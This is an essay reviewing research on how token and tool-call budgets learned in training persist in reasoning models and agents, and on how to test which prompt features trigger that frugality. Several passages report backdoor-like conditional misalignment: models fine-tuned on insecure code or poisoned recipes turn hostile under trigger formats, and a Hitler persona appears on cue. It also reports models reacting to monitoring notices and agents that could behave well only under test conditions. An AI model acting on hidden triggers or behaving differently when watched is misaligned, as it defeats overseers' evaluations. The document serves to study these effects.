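The model trained under the 4k cap scored 34.8 percentage points above the base model with 4k tokens allowed, but 30.2 points below it with 64k allowed. The same reversal appeared in all 18 runs, which covered three models, two caps each and three random seeds. Gemma trained with a 1k cap wrote 1,050 tokens on average, compared with 6,850 for its base model, and scored 24.8 points lower when both could use 16k.

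Above the length cap used in training, the base model keeps writing more and scoring higher, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this *budget internalization*.

Part of the trained model's gain at 4k tokens comes from giving an answer before the limit. When the researchers interrupted the base model at 4k tokens and made it answer at once, its accuracy rose from 0.6% to 9.4%. That accounts for about a quarter of the trained model's advantage, so the rest must come from making more progress in the same number of tokens.

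In one of the runs with a 4k-token cap, 22% of the answers ran past 4k tokens, and nearly all of those finished before 8k. The training had shortened the model's answers in general without teaching it to stop at the cap.

Extra tokens clearly help in these tests, which many reports of frugality fail to show. The base model gains almost 40 points between 16k and 64k tokens. A trained model that stops at 5k therefore misses gains that its base model could have made, although the trained model may no longer be able to make them even with more tokens.

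The study has no matched control, which here would be a model trained on the same problems with room to finish them.

The models also wrote less on subjects and formats outside the training set. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The Qwen model with the 8k cap wrote 4,560 tokens per science question, compared with the base model's 11,150, and 8,310 per programming problem, compared with 38,320. With 64k tokens allowed, its accuracy was only 2.2 points lower than the base model's on the science questions and 1.0 point lower on the programming problems. The model with the 4k cap lost about nine points on each.

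Much of the saving on programming came from tokens the base model had wasted. It had still not finished 45% of its programs at 64k tokens, and those unfinished attempts account for roughly three quarters of its average length. Cutting them does not lower accuracy, because an unfinished program scores zero.

Transfer also worked in the other direction. The researchers trained Qwen under a 4k cap on program-generated puzzles of 104 kinds, then tested it on AIME. It scored 31.1 points above the base model at 4k and 25.0 points below it at 64k. Since the puzzles differ from the exam in content and wording, the model's frugality can't depend on the appearance of one kind of mathematics prompt. But all of these tests pair one question with one answer, so they provide little evidence about settings that look very different.

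### Stating the budget and leaving it out

Lamb and colleagues' study doesn't test how a model trained with a stated budget works without one, but Zavidnyi and colleagues report a version of this test in an appendix. They inserted the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget", with N set to 4k or 16k, just after the marker that opens Qwen's reasoning. They trained a separate model with each sentence, then tested both models and the base model on AIME with and without the sentence.

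| Model | Budget in the sentence | Average tokens without it | Average tokens with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4k | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Base | 16k | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Trained with the 4k sentence | 4k | 5,600 | 2,500 | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with the 16k sentence | 16k | 10,600 | 9,300 | 65.0% | 59.4% |

The base model wrote the same amount whether the sentence granted it 4k or 16k, so it was not following the number.

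The model trained with the 4k budget sentence wrote 5,600 tokens when the sentence was missing. That is about a fifth of the base model's output and close to the 4,970 tokens of the models that were never given a budget sentence. If its short outputs had depended on the sentence, the model should have gone back to writing at length without it.

If the base model is used in place of a matched control, retained saving is about 1.04 for the 4k sentence and 1.18 for the 16k sentence. The values exceed 1 because the base model also writes less when given the sentence. By this measure, the whole saving remained after the sentence was removed.

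However, the design made that outcome likely. Every training prompt included the same sentence with the same number, and the cap always applied, so the model never had a reason to learn to behave differently without the sentence. Lamb and colleagues trained agents on six budget sizes, and those agents learned to adjust to the stated number for some resources. A model trained with varied budgets, some of them generous, might lengthen its output much more when the prompt leaves the budget out. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training across several budgets as a possible remedy but leave it to future work.

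The figures with the sentence present are less certain, because the appendix gives two conflicting accounts of the test. According to a figure caption, the model could always use 64k tokens, regardless of the budget given in the sentence. According to the text, models trained with the sentence were "mechanically truncated at the stated budget".

If the cutoff applied during testing, it could explain most of the drop from 52.2% to 38.3%. For the models that never saw a sentence, cutting off answers at 4k lowers accuracy by a similar amount, from 48.1% to 35.9%, and reduces average answer length from 4,970 to 3,150. The cutoff would exaggerate the saving with the cue, making the retained saving look smaller than it was, so it would not weaken the case for persistence.

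The researchers also varied whether the sentence appeared in the user's message, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede it) or after the reasoning marker. They trained one model for each position under a 4k cap, then tested it with the sentence in the same position and a 32k cap. Placement only slightly affected length and accuracy in both the base and the trained models. They didn't train a model with the sentence in one position and test it in another, and they never told a model that it could write as much as it liked.

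### Forcing the model to continue

The results so far could mean either that the model holds back or that it has lost the ability to use more tokens. To tell which, Zavidnyi and colleagues took answers from Qwen trained with the 4k cap, deleted the final answer and the marker that ends the reasoning, added the word "Wait", and had the model continue. They did this up to four times per answer, with 64k tokens allowed.

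On AIME, the model wrote 2,580 more tokens on average, but its accuracy did not change and remained about 30 points below the base model's. If training had only taught the model to stop early, the extra reasoning should have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers conclude that training also compressed the reasoning itself.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on restraint, in which the model stops even though reasoning a little longer would give a better answer. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't reason at length.

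The main problem is that the intervention never brought the trained model into the range where the base model benefits most from extra reasoning. It added 2,580 tokens, for a total of roughly 8k, while the base model averages 27k and makes most of its gains beyond 8k. Each of the four insertions produced about 650 tokens before the model ended its reasoning again. This would happen whether the model had a strong habit of finishing quickly or had nothing useful left to write.

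The insertion may also disrupt the model by reopening a line of thought it had closed, which would rarely have happened in training. In the paper's printed example, the model had already found the correct answer to a logarithm problem. After the insertions, it checked the same result several times in much the same way, then wrote out the solution again. Such rechecking is unlikely to correct a wrong answer and could replace a right one. Accuracy with 64k allowed didn't fall on any of the three test sets, so there was no large net harm. But the insertions could have corrected some answers and spoiled as many others, and the paper doesn't report those counts separately.

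Zavidnyi and colleagues left out a useful control, which is to apply the same treatment to answers that the base model had finished by itself. If "Wait" does not help there either, its failure on the trained model shows only that the word is a poor way of getting useful reasoning out of this family of models. They also tested only one trained model.

The results on the other two test sets are more mixed than the result on AIME. The trained model's deficit was about nine points on each. Forced continuation raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the science questions and by 5.0 on programming, more than half the gap there. These gains are small and could be partly noise, but if they are real, some of the shortfall in programming came from stopping too soon.

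Other tests of a model's ability, such as briefly fine-tuning it on long solutions, would not depend on how it reacts to one word. The researchers have released their trained models, so others could run these tests on them without repeating the training.

### What in the training causes it

Zavidnyi and colleagues next changed one element of the training at a time, using Qwen with an 8k cap. Their algorithm draws eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives AIME accuracy with the training cap and with 64k tokens. Most margins of error are between six and eleven points, and each variant had a single run.

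| Training | Accuracy at 8k | Accuracy at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Unfinished answers left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty for nearing the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished answers made to conclude, then scored | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Different weighting of long and short answers | 48.4% | 55.6% |
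| Weak pull towards the base model | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Stronger pull towards the base model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions cut at 4k | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The difficulty of the problems determines how often the cap cuts an answer off. The share of the base model's answers that exceed 8k tokens is 24% on the easy set (grade-school problems), 79% on the standard set and 99% on the hard set. A model that seldom reaches the cap keeps most of its ability to gain from longer reasoning.

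How the program scores an unfinished answer matters even more. In one variant, when an answer reached the cap, the researchers closed its reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to state a result. That result earned the usual reward instead of an automatic zero. The model trained this way did almost as well as the base model at 64k.

As suggested earlier, an agent might lose the ability to make long attempts if training never lets it finish one. This model never reasoned past 8k in training either, yet at test it used 64k about as well as the base model. Lack of practice alone evidently does not remove the skill, at least over 300 training steps. But the model's accuracy at 8k did not improve, so the training may have changed it very little.

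The effect occurs even when long answers aren't penalised. When the researchers left unfinished answers out of the update, so that those answers were neither rewarded nor penalised, accuracy at 64k still fell to 59.7%. Reinforcing the correct answers that fit within the cap was enough to make the model favour short ones. Adding a penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap made accuracy at 64k fall somewhat further.

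The "pull towards the base model" is KL regularization, which lowers the training objective as the model's word-by-word probabilities move away from the base model's. A stronger pull preserved more accuracy at 64k but lost part of the gain at 8k. Other variants showed the same tradeoff, and none kept both the full gain at 8k and the base model's performance at 64k.

The effect also appears without reinforcement learning. For the last two rows, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, all with at most 4k tokens of reasoning. One set contained solutions that had ended naturally. For the other, they cut off longer reasoning at 4k, prompted the model for an answer and kept the cases with correct answers. Training on the naturally short solutions didn't hurt accuracy, while training on the cut ones reduced accuracy at 64k to about half the base model's.

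Zavidnyi and colleagues say the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ends naturally, but the sets probably differ in difficulty too, since a solution that ends within 4k is more likely to come from an easy problem. Even so, the contrast shows that brief examples don't by themselves stop a model from benefiting from length. Examples of answering before the reasoning is complete seem to cause the problem. The model fine-tuned on cut solutions didn't level off at its training length. Its accuracy rose from 18.5% at 8k to 37.7% at 32k, so it had evidently kept some ability to use long answers, whereas the model with the standard reinforcement training gained nothing beyond 16k.

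These comparisons identify conditions that produce the effect, but they don't show what the model has learned. The researchers write that they can't tell from their measurements whether it represents the cap explicitly or has just shifted towards shorter answers.

### Length penalties and untrained subjects

Two other studies trained models on mathematics to write less and found that they also wrote less on subjects outside the training. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, an answer loses reward in proportion to how far it exceeds a target length:

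reward = r − λ × max(0, L/T − 1)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length, T is the target, and the result is kept between −1 and 1. The penalty weight λ rises while the average answer is longer than the target and falls while it is shorter. Answers could run to about 31k tokens in training, so the pressure to shorten them came mainly from the penalty rather than from a tight cap.

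A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, with a target of 4,000 tokens, shortened its answers from 10,943 tokens to 3,908 on GPQA and from 6,099 to 2,222 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its accuracy rose slightly on both.

A larger model, trained with a target of 12k tokens, gives stronger evidence. Its answers on MMLU-Pro averaged only 4,742 tokens before training, so few of them can have been long enough to incur the penalty, but they still became 18% shorter. The model had therefore learned to shorten answers that were already well within the target, not just to keep below it.

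Li and colleagues' training record also includes a run in which the charge nearly disappeared. With the 4k target, λ peaked at about step 150 and was near zero by step 450, because the answers had become short enough. They then settled at around 2k tokens with almost no penalty left. This resembles frugality persisting without a charge, though λ would have risen again if the average length had gone back above 4k. A cleaner test would fix λ at zero and continue training long enough to see whether the answers get longer again.

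In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models under caps of 4k or 8k tokens and tested them with a cap of about 32k. They gave no explicit reward for brevity. But when all 32 attempts at a problem were correct, they truncated any attempt whose length was more than three standard deviations above the group's average, then scored it again. A truncated attempt generally loses its answer, and therefore its reward.

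Training with the 4k cap cut their smallest model's token use from 9,826 to 3,036 on GPQA with no change in accuracy, and from 13,706 to 4,481 on LiveCodeBench with a gain of about five points. The model also wrote about 80% less on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests.

One of their comparisons suggests that cutting outliers played a minor part. A model trained under the same 8k cap, but without cutting outliers, still shortened its AIME 2024 answers from 15,498 tokens to 6,879, compared with 5,151 when outliers were cut. More than four fifths of the reduction therefore came from the rest of the training, which included the cap.

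In most of these results accuracy held steady or rose, so the models were mainly dropping useless text. The results are good evidence that brevity carries over to new subjects, but poor evidence that models will give up useful text. The exceptions resemble Zavidnyi and colleagues' findings. Wu and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on AIME 2024 before training, 65.3% after training with a 4k cap, and 73.2% with an 8k cap. A tight cap seems to lower accuracy more when a model already makes good use of long answers.

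The harm from a length limit may not show up on the subjects used in training. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that larger token budgets in training can keep raising accuracy on untrained mathematical topics after accuracy on the trained ones has levelled off. A developer who chooses the smallest cap that looks harmless in validation could unknowingly give up performance on other topics.

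### From tokens to tool calls

A model that shortens its reasoning makes no purchase decisions, sees no balance, and gets no feedback after each token on what more reasoning would bring. A search agent reads the result of each search and can infer as it works that it isn't being charged, so the same training might leave it with a less durable habit of frugality.

It is also easier to imagine a model being unable to use extra tokens well than being unable to use extra searches well. To turn 30k tokens of reasoning into a better answer, a model must keep a long argument coherent, try new approaches and notice its errors. Making a thirtieth search requires the same action as making the tenth, although choosing a useful query and combining thirty results also take skill. A model that can't benefit from longer reasoning may still be able to benefit from more searches.

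Training a model to use less of one resource doesn't necessarily make it use less of another. Wu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a tool-use benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, before and after training it on mathematics under a 16k-token cap. The trained model thought more briefly between actions, writing 27% fewer tokens per response, but it took about as many steps per task (3.07, compared with 3.03 before).

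The benchmark's tasks are short and may need only about three steps, so this result doesn't show how the model would behave with dozens of useful calls available. It does show why token counts are a poor substitute for counting calls. They are also a poor substitute for measuring money and computing time, since a model that reasons briefly can still order an expensive search or start a long job with a single line.

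## Changing the surface features of penalised environments

Agents can evidently stay frugal when the subject matter of their tasks changes. But Zavidnyi and colleagues kept the single-question, single-answer format, and Lamb and colleagues kept the budget text, so neither study shows which features of the training environment frugality depends on.

Researchers can vary an environment's surface features (its wording, layout and names) while keeping the tasks the same. At test time, they change one feature at a time. If a change makes a trained agent spend more, the original feature was probably triggering its frugality. In training, they vary the features between episodes so that no single one predicts the charge, which should make the agent less likely to learn to be frugal only when a particular feature is present.

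### Seven changes to make at test

Suppose an agent's training prompts all had the line "You have 20 tool calls for this task" above the question, followed by a balance that fell after each call. The table gives an example of each change and the behaviour to expect from an agent that understands the text and responds only to the penalty for each call.

| Change | Example | An agent that follows the cost should |
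|---|---|---|
| Reword the budget line | "Use your tools at most 20 times." | Economise as before |
| Move it | The same line below the question instead of above it | Economise as before |
| Rename the currency | "You have 20 credits, and each tool call takes one." | Economise as before |
| Switch the resource | "You have 20 minutes", with no limit on calls | Save time, and limit calls only if they are slow |
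| Negate the mention | "You do not have a limit of 20 tool calls." | Make more calls |
| Keep the look, drop the charge | The old line stays, but the balance remains at 20 after every call and a price-list tool shows a price of zero | Make more calls |
| Keep the charge, drop the look | No budget line, but an invoice among the task files shows that the client pays $1 for each call | Economise as before |

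(Removing the line and saying nothing about cost is the silent condition described earlier.)

Renaming the currency and switching the resource test different things. If a call now takes one credit, calls are as scarce as before, so the new name should make no difference. Switching to a time limit makes time scarce instead. An agent that has learned to conserve whatever is scarce should start saving time, while one that has only learned to make few calls will keep doing so and may waste time.

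Changing features one at a time can miss a trigger if the agent has two. Suppose that either the budget line or the layout of the prompt is enough to make the agent economise. Changing only one of them has no effect because the other is still there, so an experimenter who ran only those two tests would wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered. One version of the test should therefore change all the surface features at once. If the agent stops economising, the experimenter can restore features one at a time to find which ones make it frugal again.

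Researchers should also test the matched control on every version, because a model may attend more to a budget line at the end of a prompt than to the same line at the start, whether or not it was trained under a penalty.

Nobody appears to have tested a penalty-trained agent on this set of changes. Zavidnyi and colleagues came closest when they compared sentence positions, but they never moved the sentence between training and test.

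### Setting appearance against cost

During training, a penalised environment's appearance and its charge always occur together, so the agent could be frugal in response to either. Langosco and colleagues studied a similar ambiguity by rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then testing it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so only a test that separated them could show which one the agent was following.

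A penalty-trained agent can be tested in environments that look penalised but charge nothing, and in environments that charge but don't look penalised. These tests separate the effect of the surface features from the effect of the charge. Adding environments with both and environments with neither gives the experiment four conditions. The counts below are invented.

| | Evidence that calls cost money | Evidence that calls are free |
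|---|---|---|
| Familiar budget line and layout | 10 calls | 14 calls |
| Unfamiliar layout, no budget line | 22 calls | 28 calls |

The difference between the rows in each column shows the effect of appearance. The familiar look lowers the count by 12 when calls cost money and by 14 when they are free, an average of 13. The difference between the columns in each row shows the effect of cost. Evidence of a cost lowers the count by 4 with the familiar look and by 6 without it, an average of 5. This agent responds to both appearance and cost, but much more to appearance.

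An agent with pure cue-conditioned economy would make 10 calls in each cell of the top row and 30 in each cell of the bottom row. An agent with pure cost inference would make 10 calls in each cell of the left column and 30 in each cell of the right. A stably frugal agent would make 10 calls in every cell, but so would an agent that was unable to make more.

The agent can respond to a cost only if it sees evidence of one, such as an invoice. If invoices had accompanied the penalty in training, they would be another budget cue, and the agent might respond to them out of habit. An agent that never saw an invoice in training has had little chance to form that habit, so if it economises after reading one, it has probably worked out that calls cost money and acted on that conclusion.

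Even then, the agent might be reacting to any mention of money, which can be tested by changing the price. In the running example, twenty extra calls raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, so they are worth making only if each costs less than 0.5% of the value of a correct answer. If the task files state that the client values a correct answer at $100, the break-even price is 50 cents per call. At $1 per call, the agent should stop at ten calls, as it did in training. At 20 cents, it should go on to thirty, because the extra calls cost $4 and add $10 in expected value. An agent that stops at ten calls at both prices is reacting to the charge without weighing it against the benefit.

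The matched control may also cut back when it sees the invoice, because language models read about invoices before any penalty training. If the control cuts back as much as the penalty-trained agent, that agent infers costs, but the penalty did not teach it to.

### How far a trained response to a cue extends

No published results fill in that four-way table for thrift, but experiments on another kind of cue give some idea of what to expect. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which point to an answer without giving any evidence for it. Language models often abandon a correct answer to agree with a wrong hint. *Consistency training* is meant to prevent this by training the model to answer the same way with the hint as without it.

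The researchers compared four methods on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method fine-tunes the model on prompts with hints, using the answers it gave without hints as targets. A second makes the model's activations on the hinted prompt resemble those on the plain prompt, and a third does the same for its attention patterns. The last uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted letter about as often as it would without the hint. In training, the hint always came before the question. The test used six wordings of the hint, three of them new, and put each one in four positions.

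All four methods made the models follow the trained type of hint less often. The effect was usually large when the hint came before the answer options and much smaller when it came after them. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, the methods that match activations or attention reduced wrong-hint following by less than a tenth on both models, and the fine-tuning method made Llama follow wrong hints more often than before. Changing the hint's wording mattered less than changing its position. Newly worded hints placed before the options lost about as much influence as familiar ones.

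Reinforcement learning on Llama was the exception. The share of wrong-hint following that it removed was 23 percentage points lower when the hint came just after the options than when it came at the start, compared with 83 to 87 points lower for the other methods. Reinforcement learning also seemed to work across positions on Gemma, but that model had started to favour the letter D, which it chose on 54% of questions without any hint. A model that answers D regardless of the hint will appear to resist every hint that names another letter. With a stricter count that allowed for this, the advantage over fine-tuning disappeared.

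The training also didn't teach the models to distinguish good hints from bad. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly by itself and added a hint naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the two rates fell by almost the same amount. A model can satisfy each training objective by ignoring the hint, so it doesn't need to learn when a hint is right.

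These models are small and answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Their training weakened a response they already had, whereas a penalty builds one up. Still, the results suggest how a test of frugality could go wrong.

A developer might try to make an agent ignore outdated budget text by training it to make the same number of calls with the text as without it. If every training prompt has the text at the top, a test with the text at the top may show complete success. The agent could still make fewer calls when the same sentence appears in a document it opens halfway through a task. Testing only with outdated text would also not show whether the agent has learned to ignore all budget text, including real limits. The test should therefore include both real and outdated budget text, in several positions, on the same tasks.

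One of the study's controls shows why a test of thrift needs a matched control. It used the same answers for fine-tuning as the full method but left the hints out of the prompts. On Gemma, this alone reduced following of the trained type of hint by two thirds as much as the full method did. On Llama, it increased hint following. Without this control, readers would have credited the hints in the training data with an effect on Gemma that came largely from fine-tuning in general.

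Gupta and colleagues also examined the few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the prompt) that carry a hint's influence to the answer. Resetting those heads to the values they take without a hint corrected 60–91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the mechanism's influence, but the model still used it, so a behaviour that disappears from one set of prompts may still be available to the model.

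### When ordinary prompts show nothing

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking case of a behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. One proposed remedy is to train the model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations.

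The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of the two and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the plain questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the code data. With this instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on a mixture with only 20% insecure code, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. The format alone doesn't cause this, since GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the formatted questions before fine-tuning.

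A topic can also be a trigger. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

The plain questions gave clean results because they contained none of the features that accompanied the bad examples in training. A test on prompts unlike the training data shows little about how the model behaves when familiar features return. The same limitation applies to tests of thrift, in two directions.

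An agent may use resources freely in every unfamiliar test, leading its developer to believe that the penalty had no lasting effect. If a customer then asks for thorough research in a prompt that happens to be laid out like the penalised tasks, the agent may stop after ten searches and give a worse answer. The customer would have no way of knowing why.

Alternatively, the agent may look frugal in every test but use resources heavily when something triggers it. A developer might penalise tool calls in search tasks but not in coding tasks, and the agent could learn to limit its calls except where it sees code. If all the tests involve search, the agent will look frugal. Anyone relying on the penalty to curb acquisitive behaviour would discover the exception only when the agent was working in a code repository with plenty of computing time available.

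Dubiński and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, not reinforcement learning. They also studied a tendency towards hostile answers, which differs from a habit of making ten calls. But they show that a behaviour can be absent from hundreds of ordinary answers and still appear in more than a fifth of answers after the format changes, so testing only on prompts unlike those used in training can't establish that a behaviour is absent.

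### Separating the words from their meaning

The negated line in the table of changes ("You do not have a limit of 20 tool calls") keeps nearly all the words of the budget text but reverses their meaning. If the agent still economises, it is probably responding to the words themselves.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, used this design to study whether notices about monitoring change how a model writes. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI has consciousness. Some sessions began with a notice that university researchers were observing, monitoring, recording and evaluating the responses. Others began with the same notice with an emphatic "NOT" added. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured how much the variety of the vocabulary grew between the first round and the last.

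It grew by 24.9% when the notice named university researchers, by 24.2% when the notice announced monitoring by an unspecified party, and by 20.6% with the negated notice. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo infer that the model was processing the meaning of the notice and not merely reacting to its keywords.

The evidence for that is thin. The differences between the negated notice and the others were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was between monitoring by university researchers and a notice that mentioned them as a passive audience, where growth was 17.7%. The negated notice also told the agents that they were isolated in a closed sandbox, so it did more than reverse the original. Every session began with some notice about observation. Sessions without one would have shown whether the negated notice had no effect or only a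 weaker one, as might happen if the keywords themselves had some influence.

Some of Dubiński and colleagues' results point the other way. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" above every training example. Developers use such instructions to excuse an unwanted behaviour during training, hoping it won't appear when the instruction is absent. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the behaviour at substantial rates, although these varied widely between models. At least some of the time, the models evidently responded more to the words the two instructions shared than to their meaning.

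In a further experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had produced itself. The exact training instruction still triggered misaligned answers in 11.6% of cases, but an instruction with the opposite meaning no longer did. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so a penalty-trained agent might have similarly narrow triggers. This is speculative, because training on the model's own answers did not consistently help across the models the researchers tried.

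The monitoring study lacked a condition, and a budget experiment can avoid that gap by comparing four prompts. One states the limit, one negates it, one doesn't mention it, and one uses the same words about something else, such as "The client's phone plan has a limit of 20 calls". An agent that reads for meaning should treat the last three alike, while one that responds to keywords should also economise when given the phone plan prompt. If the agent makes fewer calls when the limit is negated than when it isn't mentioned, the words have some effect despite the negation.

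### Varying the surface during training

Researchers can also try to prevent an agent from becoming dependent on a particular feature. In CoinRun, the video game described earlier, the agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of them made the agent much better at going for the coin, and more randomising helped further.

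Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variation wasn't enough in a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed the reward within a region at the top right. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

A program generated a new arrangement of obstacles for each of the original CoinRun levels. The agent learned to cope with different obstacles, but the coin was still always at the end of the level. Similarly, training an agent on ten thousand different questions won't stop it from relying on a budget line that accompanies every one of them. The variation has to affect the feature that predicts the charge.

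In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to language models. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions and made X the correct answer half the time, so the claim carried no information about which answer would earn the reward. The reward also included a bonus for resisting a wrong claim and a penalty for following one.

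After training with claims about majority opinion only, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, also did better with other kinds of misleading text. On validation questions with irrelevant information that favoured a wrong answer, its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 73.9%. Before training, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher when that information favoured the right answer; afterwards, the gap was 8 points.

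The results for the trained type of claim were weaker on the same questions. After training, the model scored 78.3% when the majority claim was right and 68.7% when it was wrong, so the gap grew from eight points to about ten. Its accuracy rose by seven points when the claim was right and by about five when it was wrong, but by more than twice as much when there was no claim, from 66.2% to 80.8%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model answering better in general and not from relying less on the claim. These gaps are imprecise with only 246 questions, but they illustrate why an experimenter should compare true and false cues as well as overall scores.

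Applied to frugality, the method can serve two different aims, depending on what the developer lets the agent observe. If the charge applies to random episodes and nothing reveals which, the agent can't treat them differently, so it will learn the number of calls that gives the best average return. In the running example, a charge of 0.01 per call in half of the episodes averages 0.005 per call, which is the break-even point at which ten calls and thirty both return 0.65. If more than half of the episodes carry the charge, the agent does best on average by making ten calls in every episode, so this kind of training favours stable frugality.

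If every charged episode instead includes truthful information about its charge, in a form that keeps changing, the agent can earn more by telling charged episodes from free ones. It can't rely on any single phrase to do that, so it has to work out the cost from the meaning of the text, and the training favours cost inference. Developers should hide the charge if they want an agent to be restrained when nothing costs anything, and reveal it in many forms if they want the agent to spend in proportion to the price.

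In both cases, some free episodes should have the familiar look and some charged episodes an unfamiliar one. Otherwise the look still perfectly predicts whether an episode is charged, however much the rest of the prompt varies.

Further properties of the training environment may affect whether agents keep their abilities in other environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household simulator, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Training usually lowered the model's success in environments it had not trained in.

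Success held up best after training in environments that gave the agent a lot of text to read at each step and required long plans. Realism seemed to matter less. In the laboratory, the model did better after training on Sokoban (13.0% success) than after training in the household simulator (10.0%), although the household tasks look much more like the laboratory's. The researchers call this evidence indicative, not conclusive, because they had only four environments to compare.

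In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in about half of the training attempts. For the version of the model that had first learned from example runs, this raised total success in the untrained environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. Mostly, the added details reduced the damage done by training rather than lifting the model above its starting level.

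The study measured success, not thrift, and random details could affect the two differently. An agent whose skills transfer well to a new environment is easier to test there, because it can make use of extra calls if it chooses to. But adding irrelevant text about walls would leave a budget line just as informative about the charge, so random details may help abilities transfer without making thrift less dependent on that line.

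### Which variations to test

A sceptic can object that this testing could go on forever, because a prompt has an unlimited number of features and an agent that stays frugal through a hundred changes may stop being frugal at the next. Dubiński and colleagues likewise argue that somebody who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the triggers, and that searching through all the possible ones may not be practical.

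*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worry applies to leading commercial models. Developers assemble training data from separate sets, each intended to teach one behaviour, and a model can also learn whatever else the examples in a set have in common. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The reply contained the correct sum, so something about the form of the question had triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

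Researchers can estimate how an agent behaves across a defined population of prompts by testing it on a random sample, but no experiment can show that the agent is frugal under every possible prompt. Gupta and colleagues placed six hint wordings in four positions, which gives a small population of 24 hint placements that other researchers could reuse. A similar population for testing frugality could combine several budget wordings, positions, currencies, layouts and sets of tool names.

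A random sample also lets an experimenter put an upper limit on how common exceptions are likely to be. If 5% of the prompts in the population would make the agent stop being frugal, the chance of missing all of them in 60 independent draws is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. An experimenter who finds no exception in 60 draws can therefore be fairly confident that exceptions make up less than 5% of that population. Rarer exceptions may remain, and the result doesn't apply to prompts outside the population. If the experimenter had sampled only ordinary chat questions, even a very large sample would have missed the Python template.

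The choice of population therefore matters more than the sample size, and the training data is the natural place to start. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, around a fixed list of prompt attributes they had extracted from a public training set, such as the query being in Russian or restricting the form of the answer. The tool combines up to five attributes, has a language model write prompts that fit them, and scores the target model's replies for a specified fault. It then repeats the process, sampling more often from the attributes that produced high scores.

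The same procedure could look for triggers of thrift by scoring each prompt on how many fewer calls the penalty-trained agent makes than the matched control. Searching for the lowest scores would show where the agent fails to economise. Because the search seeks out extreme cases, it can't show how often the agent economises overall, so the random sample would still be needed.

To check whether the failures they found were flukes, Murray and colleagues reworded each of their top prompts 20 times and collected 100 replies to every version. The failures became only slightly less common, which suggests that they depended on something broader than the exact phrasing.

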